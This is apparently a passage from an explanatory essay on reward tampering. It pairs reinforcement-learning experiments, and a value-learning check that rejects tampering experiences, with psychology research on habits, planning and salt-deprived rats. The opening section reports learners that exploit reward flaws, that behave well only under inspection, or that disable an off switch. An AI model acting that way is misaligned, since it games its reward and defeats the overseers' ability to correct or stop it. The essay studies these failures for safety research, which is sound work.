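| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

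Completing the task honestly in both versions would have earned 1.8 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa began by doing this because of how they broke ties, but then learned policies that earned less. The evolution strategy needed far more training, but it learned to behave well under inspection and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, because a supervisor can see from their failures that the reward has a flaw.

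A learner that ignores interventions does worse in some environments. In a grid where a supervisor could stop the learner, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In another grid, drinking whisky gave a small reward but made most later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later analysis of the same setting, notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal.

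Policy gradients, the methods in Turner's argument, fit neither group. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* reports an experiment with three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment favoured whichever levers the policy chose least. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst lever and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best lever and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best two and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave describing REINFORCE's behaviour precisely to future work, so their theorems do not show what a policy-gradient learner would do when someone blocks the button.

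### Checking an experience before learning from it

A supervisor has to recognise tampering to block it. With the method of Opryshko and colleagues, called Modification-Considering Value Learning, the learner screens its own experience instead. When a reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set threshold, the learner does the following:

1. It makes two copies of its networks. It trains one on its stored experience plus the new step, and the other on its stored experience alone, with the same number of updates.
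2. It runs both resulting policies in a model of the environment, from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with its present reward model and value function.
4. It keeps the new step if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of n steps has the same form as MuZero's, with n predicted rewards followed by a stored value for whatever comes after.

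Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model has learned only from ordinary work and predicts 0 for pressing the button. An accidental press gives a reward of 10, so the robot runs the check. The copy that trains on the press learns to go to the panel, and its policy scores 0 under the current estimates, while the other copy keeps cleaning and scores 1. The robot therefore discards the press, and its entry for "press" stays at 0. It still chooses actions from stored values, but its protection now depends on predicting how an experience would change its behaviour.

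The forecast has to cover many updates. In the table, the first press left the robot's choice in a dirty room unchanged, so comparing its behaviour just before and after that update would have shown no difference. Opryshko and colleagues tried a version that forecast only one update ahead, and it did not reliably prevent tampering. By the time the behaviour changed, the value function and reward model already favoured tampering.

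### How much the check guarantees

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for learners that score each policy to within ε of its true return, meaning the return under the reward the designer intended. The check rejects a step if learning from it would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and accepts it if doing so would raise the true return by more than 2ε. Each score is off by at most ε, so errors cannot reverse the order of two policies whose true returns differ by more than 2ε.

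For the cleaning robot, learning to press lowers the true return from 1 to 0. The guarantee therefore applies if ε is below 0.5. The difficulty is knowing ε in advance. With exact predictions of outcomes, it is at most:

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest value-function error)

In most of the grid experiments, γ was 0.95 and n was 30, so this is about 15.7 times the first error plus 0.21 times the second. Each is the largest error over all states and actions, so one bad prediction about an unfamiliar situation could make the guarantee useless. The check may still work in such cases, because the two policies share the same reward model and value function, and many of their errors cancel out.

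### Results in seven tasks

Each of the seven test tasks offered reward that the designer did not intend:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of unearned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move a box upwards | a cell that pays 5 but leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | avoid a forbidden cell | the penalty applies only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | water tomatoes | a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
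| Rocks and Diamonds | collect diamonds, not rocks | a switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | move a robot arm to a target | a hidden region that works like a button |
| Ant | walk forwards | a sensor fault triggered by speed and hard contact |
| HalfCheetah | run forwards | a sensor fault triggered by speed and a low front end |

The first four are grids, where the basic learner was DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The other three are simulated control tasks, where the basic learner was TD3, a related method for continuous movements. Opryshko and colleagues compared three versions of each learner: one with the check, one without it, and one trained on the true reward. They ran each version ten times.

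Unlike plain DDQN and TD3, the learners with the check roughly matched those trained on the true reward, and in three of the grids they reached good performance sooner. In HalfCheetah their average was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse in the control tasks, so the check allowed useful learning to continue.

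The check also accepted surprising rewards that did not conflict with the task. In a version of Box Moving where the extra 5 did not interfere with moving the box upwards, it rejected nothing and the learner found the best policy. Discarding every step with a surprising reward prevented learners from reaching the best performance. Replacing the reward of each rejected step with a penalty worked less well than discarding the step. The penalties discouraged tampering in both forecasts, which made later tampering harder to detect.

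Freezing the reward model without the check matched training on the true reward in five tasks but failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the frozen model was inaccurate. Nine of the ten runs there did worse than the worst run with the true reward. Using the check prevented this failure. A common alternative is to penalise a policy for departing from a known safe one. Opryshko and colleagues found no penalty strength that ranked the best policy above both the safe policy and the tampering one in any run of Rocks and Diamonds.

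### Clean data, cost and false predictions

The method needs clean initial data, so Opryshko and colleagues made safe versions of the grids in which tampering was impossible. In Box Moving, some runs avoided tampering after only 100 training steps in the safe version, and all did after 300. For the control tasks, they used random movements in the ordinary environment, since these were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. This easily provided clean data, but it would not work for the robot's simple button, which a robot acting entirely at random would press in a quarter of its first episodes.

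Most of the computation goes into training the copies. In a typical grid task, one check used 5,000 updates for each copy and 20 simulated runs of 30 steps for each policy. The learner checked only surprising rewards, which limited the increase in total training time to a factor of 1.8 in Reacher, 3.0 in Ant and 4.2 in HalfCheetah. However, tampering that raises the reward by less than the surprise threshold goes unchecked.

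Detection became less reliable when the environment looked different from the clean data. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten made rejections less consistent, although the change was purely visual. The method also cannot reject exploitation that the initial reward model already rewards. In the boat race example that Opryshko and colleagues give, a reward model that had learned to reward the boosts would assign high reward to collecting them forever.

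The check also depends on the model that predicts outcomes. In most experiments, the learner scored policies with the environment's true dynamics, which a real robot would not have. In Box Moving, a model learned from 50 episodes of random exploration worked just as well. But in Tomato Watering, the check worked only with a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. If the model instead predicts what the learner will see, the bucket appears to water every tomato, so the policy that uses it gets a high score. The learner then keeps the experience and learns to tamper, much as a planner that scores camera images would tape a photograph over the lens.

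## Habit and planning in animals and people

Psychologists have long contrasted stored values with planning. According to Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", animals repeat actions that have brought reward. Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that animals also learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings and use it to plan. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food fits both accounts. It may press out of habit, or because it expects food and wants it.

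### Spoiling the food

To separate these explanations, experimenters change the value of the food after the rat has learned to press. The procedure, called outcome devaluation, has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food less attractive, either by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers food.

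The last stage withholds the food because a rat that got the spoiled food there could learn a new, lower value for pressing. Without the food, a rat that acts on a stored value should press as much as before, because that value dates from when the food was good. A rat that predicts the food should press less from the start. Psychologists call pressing "goal-directed" if it drops after the food is spoiled and "habitual" if it doesn't.

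In a 1982 experiment, Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose, giving some 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Pairing the sucrose with illness then reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewarded presses, but not in those with 500.

Both kinds of control can exist in one animal. In a later experiment, each rat earned about 500 rewards by pressing one lever and 50 of a different reward by pressing another lever in a different box. Rats that had first eaten their fill of a reward pressed less for it on the lightly trained lever, but not on the heavily trained one.

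*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experimental evidence that brain damage can remove one kind of control and leave the other. Rats whose dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, is damaged or short of dopamine learn the task fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, has the opposite effect, and rats keep pressing for spoiled food even after moderate training. This is probably the best evidence for two systems, since damage to different regions would not obviously have opposite effects on a single system that became less flexible with practice.

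However, long training does not always produce habits. Rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation. Young children showed a similar effect when they touched pictures to start cartoon clips. After one cartoon had been repeated until it was dull, children who had always had two pictures to choose from touched that cartoon's picture less, while children who had seen only one picture at a time touched both equally.

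The evidence that practice creates habits in human adults is weaker. One experiment found the effect, but another group later reported five failed attempts to produce it, including two attempts to repeat the original result.

### Two estimates and their uncertainty

Daw and colleagues explain the results in rats with two systems that both estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward. A caching system stores one number for each action, as Q-learning does. That number contains no information about which food the action brings, so it stays the same when the food changes. A tree-search system predicts the results of an action step by step and then uses the current value of the final outcome.

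Each system also estimates its own uncertainty, as a variance that measures how widely the plausible values spread. The more certain system supplies the value of each action:

- If the tree search has the lower variance, use its estimate.
- Otherwise, use the cached estimate.

Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true probability of reward. If a system has learned that an action yields reward exactly half the time, it has no uncertainty about that action, even though the result of each attempt is unpredictable.

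Early in training, the tree search's estimates are more certain because each new experience immediately affects the estimates for all earlier actions, whereas cached value spreads backwards only one step at a time. But searching takes effort, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some error, while looking up a cached value adds none. With enough training, the cached estimate for an action several steps from the reward can therefore become more certain than the search's estimate.

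In Daw and colleagues' simulations with one lever and one food, the cache eventually took control of pressing the lever, while the tree search kept control of entering the food tray, which is one step closer to the reward. With two actions and two foods, the learner had less experience with each action, and the tree search kept control throughout. These results match the pattern in rats, although Daw and colleagues fitted only its general shape and consider the evidence about the food tray less persuasive.

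The rule applies to each action separately and favours planning where experience is scarce. If the cleaning robot worked this way, it might clean rooms from habit, having done so often, but use its planner to evaluate the button, which it has never pressed. Adding stored values to a planner would then give little protection against tampering that the robot has never tried.

### A rare turn in a two-step game

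Devaluation tests behaviour that an animal has already learned. To look for planning during learning, researchers often use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) used a simplified version. The player picks one of two pictures, A or B. Picture A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen 30% of the time, and picture B does the reverse. Each screen then gives a coin with a probability that drifts slowly during the game.

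Suppose the player picks A, lands on the yellow screen by a rare turn and gets a coin. A caching learner credits A, which it has just chosen, and picks it again. A planner raises its estimate for the yellow screen and switches to B, the more reliable way to get there. If every estimate starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new values are:

Caching: A = 0.75, B = 0.5

Planning: A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

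The table compares these predictions with the behaviour of 95 people. The percentages in the last column come from the statistical model that Gillan and colleagues fitted to the participants' choices.

| Turn | Coin | Caching predicts | Planning predicts | How often people repeated their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | yes | repeat | repeat | 95% |
| rare | yes | repeat | switch | 92% |
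| common | no | switch | switch | 59% |
| rare | no | switch | repeat | 68% |

People repeated a choice more often after winning a coin even when the turn was rare, as caching predicts. But the coin made less difference after a rare turn than after a common one, which is a sign of planning. Researchers usually interpret this as a mix of the two strategies. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version of the game gives little incentive to plan, so people may plan less in it than they could.

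### Planners and worthless coins

Gillan and colleagues used the game to test whether people who plan are also more sensitive to devaluation. In their first experiment, 90 people played one game for gold coins and another for silver coins. After 200 rounds, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more coins of that kind would earn them nothing. Each choice cost 1 cent, so the sensible response was to stop playing that game. The screen no longer showed the results of their choices, which prevented new learning.

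The test had ten rounds of each game. A participant who played all ten rounds for the valuable coins and none for the worthless ones scored 10, and one who played both games equally often scored 0. Scores clustered at these two values. Participants scored 1.26 points higher on average for each standard deviation increase in the planning measure. The measure of caching had no detectable relation to the score.

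The low scorers apparently knew that the coins were worthless. When participants could use a mouse to collect any coins they liked, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, and the difference between the two was not significantly related to their scores.

In this experiment, a coloured border also showed which coin was at stake, so a participant could decide to stop without thinking about where the pictures led. The second experiment removed this shortcut. Its 95 participants played a single game in which one screen gave gold coins and the other silver, and they had to choose a picture in every round. Again, those who had planned more during learning were better at avoiding the worthless coins, while how much they had relied on caching made no detectable difference.

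The evidence supports identifying planning with goal-directed behaviour, but it is only a correlation across people. The evidence that habits come from cached values is much weaker. Gillan and colleagues suggest that habits may be a default that planning overrides, but also that caching may be unrelated to the tendency to form habits.

### Planning that trains stored values

Planning could also affect a choice in advance, if people use it to update their stored values as Dyna does. Gershman, Markman and Otto tested this with another two-step game in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. Picture A paid 2 cents and led to a screen with options worth 1 and 2 cents. Picture B paid 1 cent but led to options worth 10 and 25 cents.

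Participants learned where A and B led, then what A and B themselves paid, and then what the options on the later screens paid, without ever playing the whole game for money. Finally, they chose between A and B again. In this last stage, only the choice between A and B earned money, and no rewards were shown.

A Q-learner would keep choosing A, because it had never picked B and then received 25 cents. A planner that understood the final stage would also choose A, which paid more at that step. But a learner that had imagined picking B and then receiving the 25 cents would have a high stored value for B, so it might now choose B.

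Some participants had to count high-pitched tones during part of the experiment, which leaves less attention for planning. The table shows how often people chose B before and after they learned about the later screens.

| Condition | Chose B before | Chose B after |
|---|---|---|
| no tones | 12% | 56% |
| tones while learning about the later screens | 11% | 41% |
| same tones, in another group | 12% | 40% |
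| same tones, then three minutes of rest | 11% | 54% |
| no tones, clearer instructions | 10% | 46% |
| tones during the final choices, clearer instructions | 8% | 48% |

Counting tones during learning reduced the shift to B, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. A short rest with classical music restored the shift, as expected under Dyna if people replay and simulate experience while idle. Counting tones during the final choices had no detectable effect, which is hard to explain if people were planning at that moment.

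Gershman and colleagues accept that participants might instead have planned in the mistaken belief that the later screens still counted. Extra planning would probably have made people who shifted more take longer to choose. The researchers found no sign of this, but they treat that as weak evidence.

If their interpretation is right, people's stored values can come to favour a course of action that has never been rewarded, so the first premise would not hold for people. But the experiment was an easy case, because the participants had already tried B and received 25 cents on the later screen, and only had to combine the two things they knew. A person who had never pressed a button or learned what it paid would have less to combine.

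The two systems may also cooperate after a choice. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* describes a task in which people chose a pair of lotteries, knowing that only one of the pair would run. It proposes that people use their model of the task to infer which lottery ran, and that the caching system then gives that lottery more of the credit.

### Confusion that looks like habit

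The evidence that people mix caching and planning depends on participants understanding the task. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions, and the participants' choices then showed mostly planning, with little if any influence from caching. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) had presented the task as a story about magic carpets or spaceships, which gave a reason for the rare transitions.

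Feher da Silva and Hare also showed that a pure planner can look like a mixture of planning and caching if its model of the task is wrong. For example, a player might believe that the picture they pick affects the chance of a coin, whichever screen follows. After a rare turn and a coin, this player could reasonably pick the same picture again, and the usual analysis would count the choice as caching. They found that many participants did misunderstand the task in important ways.

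Researchers can also mistake caching for planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) showed that relatively small changes to the task can make a pure caching learner produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

These results seriously weaken the claim that the two-step task reveals two systems in people, but they do not affect the evidence from brain damage in rats. They matter less for the link between planning and devaluation, which remained after Gillan and colleagues controlled for how often each person failed a quiz on the instructions. However, someone could pass the quiz and still misunderstand how the task works.

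### Habits that store no value

Another objection is that habits may not involve stored values at all. In *Habits without Values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that an action becomes habitual simply through repetition. Each time a person or animal acts in a situation, the strength H of every available action changes as follows:

H ← H + α · (a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action performed and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. The rule does not include reward, but reward still has an indirect effect because a separate goal-directed system tends to choose rewarding actions, which then become habits through repetition.

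With α at 0.5, cleaning three rooms would raise the robot's habit of working to 0.875, the same as its cached value after three clean rooms. But the habit would reach 0.875 even if cleaning brought no reward. A first press of the button would raise the habit of pressing to 0.5, whether the register read 10 or 0.

This kind of habit would protect the robot from tampering it had not tried, much as a table of cached values would, and a large reward would not make the habit grow faster. But if another system chose to press the button often enough, the habit would become hard to remove. After a technician disconnected the button, each unrewarded press would strengthen the habit but lower a cached value. The experiments with long-trained rats do not settle which account is right, because both predict that the rats will keep pressing for spoiled food.

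*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the related possibility that people who seem to use cached values are instead repeating whole sequences of actions. In *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Collins and Cockburn object more broadly that dividing learning into two systems is too coarse. Learning also involves working memory, attention and deciding which features of a situation matter, and these processes do not fit neatly into either system. This is a reasonable warning against treating "model-free" and "model-based" as names for two parts of the brain, but the terms can still describe whether a particular choice used a prediction of its outcome.

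Recent work treats the balance between habit and planning as adjustable. In *When models matter* (2025), Held, Lesage and colleagues had people choose between two spaceships at the start of each round. Each round offered one of two pairs, and both pairs led to the same two planets. If a planet's reward rose, a planner could use this with either pair, but a caching learner would update only the value of the spaceship it had just used. Planning was therefore more useful when the pairs alternated often than when the same pair kept returning. Held and colleagues conclude that these task demands guide how much people rely on each strategy. If so, a system's past reliance on habit would be a poor guide to what it will do in a situation where planning is more useful.

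### What a spoiled outcome reveals about the aim

A rat that presses less for spoiled food has evidently used a prediction of what pressing brings. It might have wanted good food itself or the reward signal that good food produces. The test cannot distinguish these aims, because spoiled food is no longer good and produces little reward.

Devaluation experiments also cannot distinguish a current-reward planner from a signal-maximising one. The first would judge the predicted food by how much the rat dislikes it now, and the second would expect little reward from eating it, so both would stop pressing the lever. They would differ if the rat could first take a drug that made the food pleasant again, but devaluation experiments do not offer this choice. The signal-maximising planner might take the drug because it would count the future pleasure. The current-reward planner would have no reason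 to take the drug, since it would still judge the food by the rat's present dislike.

The experiments with coins come slightly closer to testing whether people would give up reward itself. Gillan and colleagues counted each coin as a reward when they analysed how people learned, yet participants who planned were more likely to give up coins that no longer earned money. People can therefore stop pursuing what an experimenter counts as reward once it no longer brings what they want. But the experiments did not measure the brain's own reward signal, so they cannot show whether these people would have stopped pursuing that signal too.

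A devaluation test could still be useful for a robot that already presses the button. If a technician disconnected the button and showed the robot the loose wire, a signal-maximising planner that understood what the loose wire meant would go back to cleaning at once. A table learner would keep going to the panel until enough unrewarded visits had lowered its stored values. The test would show how each robot had been choosing, although both had chosen the reward signal over the task while the button worked.

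## Whether animals can want a reward before experiencing it as good

Outcome devaluation makes a good outcome bad. Untried tampering is closer to the reverse, because it offers a large reward that the learner has never received. An experiment that resembles the tampering case tests whether rats will pursue salt they have only ever found unpleasant, once a change in their bodies means they would now find it pleasant.

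### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three levers. The first lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Touching a lever didn't change what the rat received. This is Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome without having to do anything to get it.

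The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, but at first no liquid followed, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good.

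The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When they saw the salt lever, more than 80% of them also made the licking movements rats make when something tastes pleasant.

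When the rats got the salt water again later that day, they showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any previous day, and less than half as many signs of disgust. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when they had recovered from the salt shortage, the lever lost much of its appeal. They had not tasted the very salty water since the test, but they had been drinking a weaker salt solution in their cages, so this second change is less clear evidence than the first.

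In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. When rats short of salt saw the lever, Fos rose by up to 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Salt shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the attraction depended on the cue and the bodily state together.

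### Why a single stored value stays negative

Suppose a learner stores one value for the salt lever, and each squirt counts as a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value is almost exactly −1 after 50 pairings. The injection changes what salt would be worth to the learner, but the stored value changes only when a new reward arrives. When the lever next appears, its value is still −1, so the learner backs away.

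The test could not have made the lever's value positive. Each appearance of the lever without salt counts as a reward of 0, which moves the value to −0.5, then −0.25, and at best leaves the learner indifferent. Even if salt had followed and counted as +1, the first taste would only have raised the value to 0. The rats approached the lever before any of these updates could happen.

The learner could instead treat "salt lever while short of salt" as a new situation with its own stored value. But *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that it might then have to taste salt in that state before learning that salt was good. Until then, a table would hold the starting value of 0, and a network would probably carry over some of the negative value learned when salt was disgusting.

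Steve Byrnes raises another possibility, that the rats were sometimes slightly short of salt while growing up and ate slightly salty food. Their stored values might then have generalised from mild shortages to a severe one. The experiment cannot rule this out, but such a value would have had to outweigh more than 50 disgusting squirts.

### Lever presses that changed only after a taste

Experiments in which rats had to act for their food or drink often gave a different result. Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson taught hungry rats to press a lever for either sugar water or dry food pellets, then made them thirsty. Only sugar water relieves thirst, but the rats that had worked for it pressed more than the others only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning, meaning that the animal has to consume an outcome in a given bodily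 state to learn what it is worth in that state.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested the change from thirst to no thirst. They ran the experiment twice, each time with 16 rats and a different flavoured drink:

1. For six days the rats alternated between days of thirst and days with free water. Half of them tasted the drink on the thirsty days, and half on the other days.
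2. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink.
3. Half of each group got free water again. The next day, all the rats could press the lever for 30 minutes, but it delivered nothing.

| First tasted the drink when | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| not thirsty | not thirsty | 40% |
| thirsty | not thirsty | 107% |
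| not thirsty | thirsty | 66% |
| thirsty | thirsty | 53% |

Rats that had tasted the drink only when thirsty pressed the lever as much as before, even after drinking all the water they wanted. Only the rats that had also tasted it when not thirsty pressed less. Each group had only eight rats, and the differences among the other three groups were not significant. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, the rats that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones. The drink had therefore lost some of its value for them, but many had not acted on this until they tasted it. Balleine had found the same pattern with food.

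These rats may have been predicting outcomes rather than acting out of habit. In a further experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. After free access to water, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. Both actions took place in the same box, so the rats must have used some knowledge of which action brought which drink. They seem to have predicted the outcome correctly and then judged it by an old value, like a planner whose reward model is out of date.

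### A prediction that the body can revalue

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats in the salt experiment relied on a kind of model. A rat that knew only that the lever led to something bad would have had no reason to change its mind about that lever when it ran short of salt. It must have predicted the saltiness itself. In a simplified form, their equation for the value of the lever is:

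value of lever = probability of salt × worth of salt in the present bodily state

When salt is certain to follow, the value is −1 in the normal state and +1 during a shortage. The prediction stays the same, and only the worth of the outcome changes.

It is harder to explain how the rat knows the salty taste's new value. An ordinary planner would search forward from the lever to the taste and recall how good it had been, but all the rat's memories of it were bad. As Dayan and Berridge put it, the search tree had no leaf for "nice saltiness". They accept that nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm for supplying one.

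The process may be quite simple. Dayan and Berridge revive Ivan Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to activate some of the same brain areas as the outcome it predicts. The lever would then take on some of the appeal that salt had at that moment, without any search through possible futures. They also cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain that researchers often associate with planning, still adjusted what they had learned about salt when they became short of it. This is strong evidence that the adjustment does not need elaborate planning.

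To explain why lever presses often lag behind changes in need, Dayan and Berridge use a proposal by Daw and colleagues that the more certain of two systems, planning or habit, takes control. A planning system might predict that a drink is worth less without thirst, but with little certainty in an unfamiliar state. Habit would then control lever pressing until the rat tasted the drink in that state. Predicting salt from a cue could involve less uncertainty because the rat does not have to judge whether its own action causes the outcome. This would account for both sets of results, but neither experiment measured how certain the rats were.

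Dayan and Berridge also warn against treating every failure to adjust as a sign of cached values. With long training, a prediction of watermelon might become a prediction of something juicy. If watermelon later made the animal ill, it could keep working for watermelon because it had learned to dislike watermelon, not juicy food in general. The animal would still be predicting an outcome, but too vaguely for the new dislike to affect its behavior.

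### Rescaling a stored value

An earlier proposal keeps the cached value and adjusts it at the moment the cue appears. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues represent the bodily state by a positive number κ (kappa). A κ of 1 leaves the learned value as it was, a higher κ makes the cue more attractive, and a lower one makes it less so. They give two versions, in which r is the learned reward that goes with the cue and V is the stored value of what comes after:

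Multiplying: κ · r + γ · V

Adding: r + log κ + γ · V

Multiplying the reward by κ works for hunger, which can make food more or less attractive. It fails for the salt lever, because no positive κ can make a negative reward positive. A negative κ could, but it would also reverse the ranking of all salty tastes, making the most disgusting the most delicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore add log κ to the reward for salt instead. If the reward r is −1.3 and nothing follows the salt, a κ of 2 gives about −0.6 and a κ of 5 gives about 0.3. The lever becomes attractive once κ passes about 3.7. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt can leave the sugar lever unaffected.

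Zhang and colleagues support the model with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Their rats heard one tone before sugar and another before very salty water. At first the neurons fired strongly only at the sugar tone. Once the rats were short of salt, the neurons fired at least as much at the salt tone, although the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state. Because a tone gives a rat no object to approach, the firing probably reflected the cue's value and not approach movements.

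Berridge worked on this model too, but he and Dayan later identified a gap in it. The brain needs information about which lever predicts salt to apply the κ for salt correctly, and a single cached value does not contain that information. The brain also has to separate the next reward from everything that follows it. Both requirements are parts of a model of the environment. The formula can therefore describe how much a value changes, but it does not explain how the brain selects the value to change.

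### One stored value for each kind of reward

Millidge and colleagues close this gap by storing more than one number. Their learner keeps a separate cached value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, and updates each by the usual rule. When it has to choose, it adds them up, with a weight for each that depends on its present needs. With salt and sugar, the sum is:

V = m₁ · V₁ + m₂ · V₂

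V₁ is the amount of salt the learner expects after a cue, V₂ is the amount of sugar, and m₁ and m₂ are their weights. The body could set each weight by comparing the level it needs with the level it has. The weight for salt would then be negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little, even the first time this happens.

Suppose the weight for salt is −1 in the normal state and +1 in a shortage, while the weight for sugar stays at +1. Suppose also that a fourth lever, which was not in the experiment, predicts salt and sugar together.

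| Lever predicts | Stored salt value | Stored sugar value | Total, normal state | Total, short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| salt and sugar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stored values are the same in both states. Only one weight changes, which makes the salt lever go from repellent to attractive before the learner has tasted anything. A learner with a single cached value could not do this. In the normal state it would store 0 both for the mixed drink and for nothing at all, so it could not distinguish the two levers by adjusting that number later.

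The change also reaches earlier cues without any search. If a light always came on one step before the salt lever, its stored salt value would be 0.9, and its total value would switch from −0.9 to 0.9 at the same moment as the lever's. A planner would have to follow the sequence from light to lever to salt, whereas this learner stores how much salt to expect but not what happens on the way. An immediate response to a change in an outcome's value therefore doesn't prove that an animal searched through possible futures, so devaluation is also a less certain test of planning.

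Whether such a learner counts as model-free depends partly on the definition. Millidge and colleagues call it model-free because it never learns which state follows which. But it does predict the kind of outcome, and Dayan and Berridge regard such prediction as the most basic feature of a model.

In a simulation, the learner reproduced the rats' sudden approach to the salt lever, although Millidge and colleagues fitted the scale that converted its values into behaviour to the data. They also reanalysed recordings of dopamine neurons, which many researchers think signal the difference between received and predicted reward. A monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The responses of 7 of the 19 neurons depended on the kind of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. If the learner cached only a single value, the responses would not need to differ in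 this way, but 19 neurons from one monkey provide only preliminary evidence.

Separate values take up little memory. In a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of object, Millidge and colleagues' learner stores 36 × 3 = 108 numbers. The successor representation, with one number for every pair of squares, needs 36 × 36 = 1,296. But it can handle any change in what the squares are worth, while their learner can handle only changes in the kinds of reward it has tracked from the start. Millidge and colleagues assume that salt is one of these because it matters so much for survival.

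The model fits the experiment by Lopez and colleagues less well. If rats stored a separate value for water and weighted it by thirst, they should have pressed the lever less as soon as they were no longer thirsty, but the rats that had tasted the drink only while thirsty did not. Separate stored values might explain how rats respond to cues, but something else must have controlled those lever presses.

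### Near and distant outcomes

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes tries to explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns about the world and an inborn part that steers the learning part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome builds a rule into the inborn part, roughly that salt is good when the body is short of it. The learning part does not contain this rule, but it can signal that salt is about to arrive, and the inborn part then reacts according to the body's state.

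In later work, Byrnes adds that the learning part sends two sorts of prediction. One sort is about particular bodily events, such as a salty taste, and fades quickly if the event is more than a few seconds or steps away. The other is a general estimate of how well things are going, which can reach much further ahead but has to be learned from experience. In the salt experiment, the squirt came straight after the lever. In the incentive learning experiments, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a dish and push open a flap to get a drink. On Byrnes's account, the drink was too distant for the inborn part to react to, so the rat relied on its general estimate, which it had learned when it was thirsty.

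Balleine's experiment with food fits this well. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing after they had eaten their fill, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Only the last step, opening the flap, adjusted to their new state without further experience. The smell of food at the flap might have been responsible, but a later, more careful study also found that incentive learning mattered more for the earlier steps.

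Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that night and was sick. The next morning, Dickinson went looking for more watermelon and began to feel ill only when close to the stalls.

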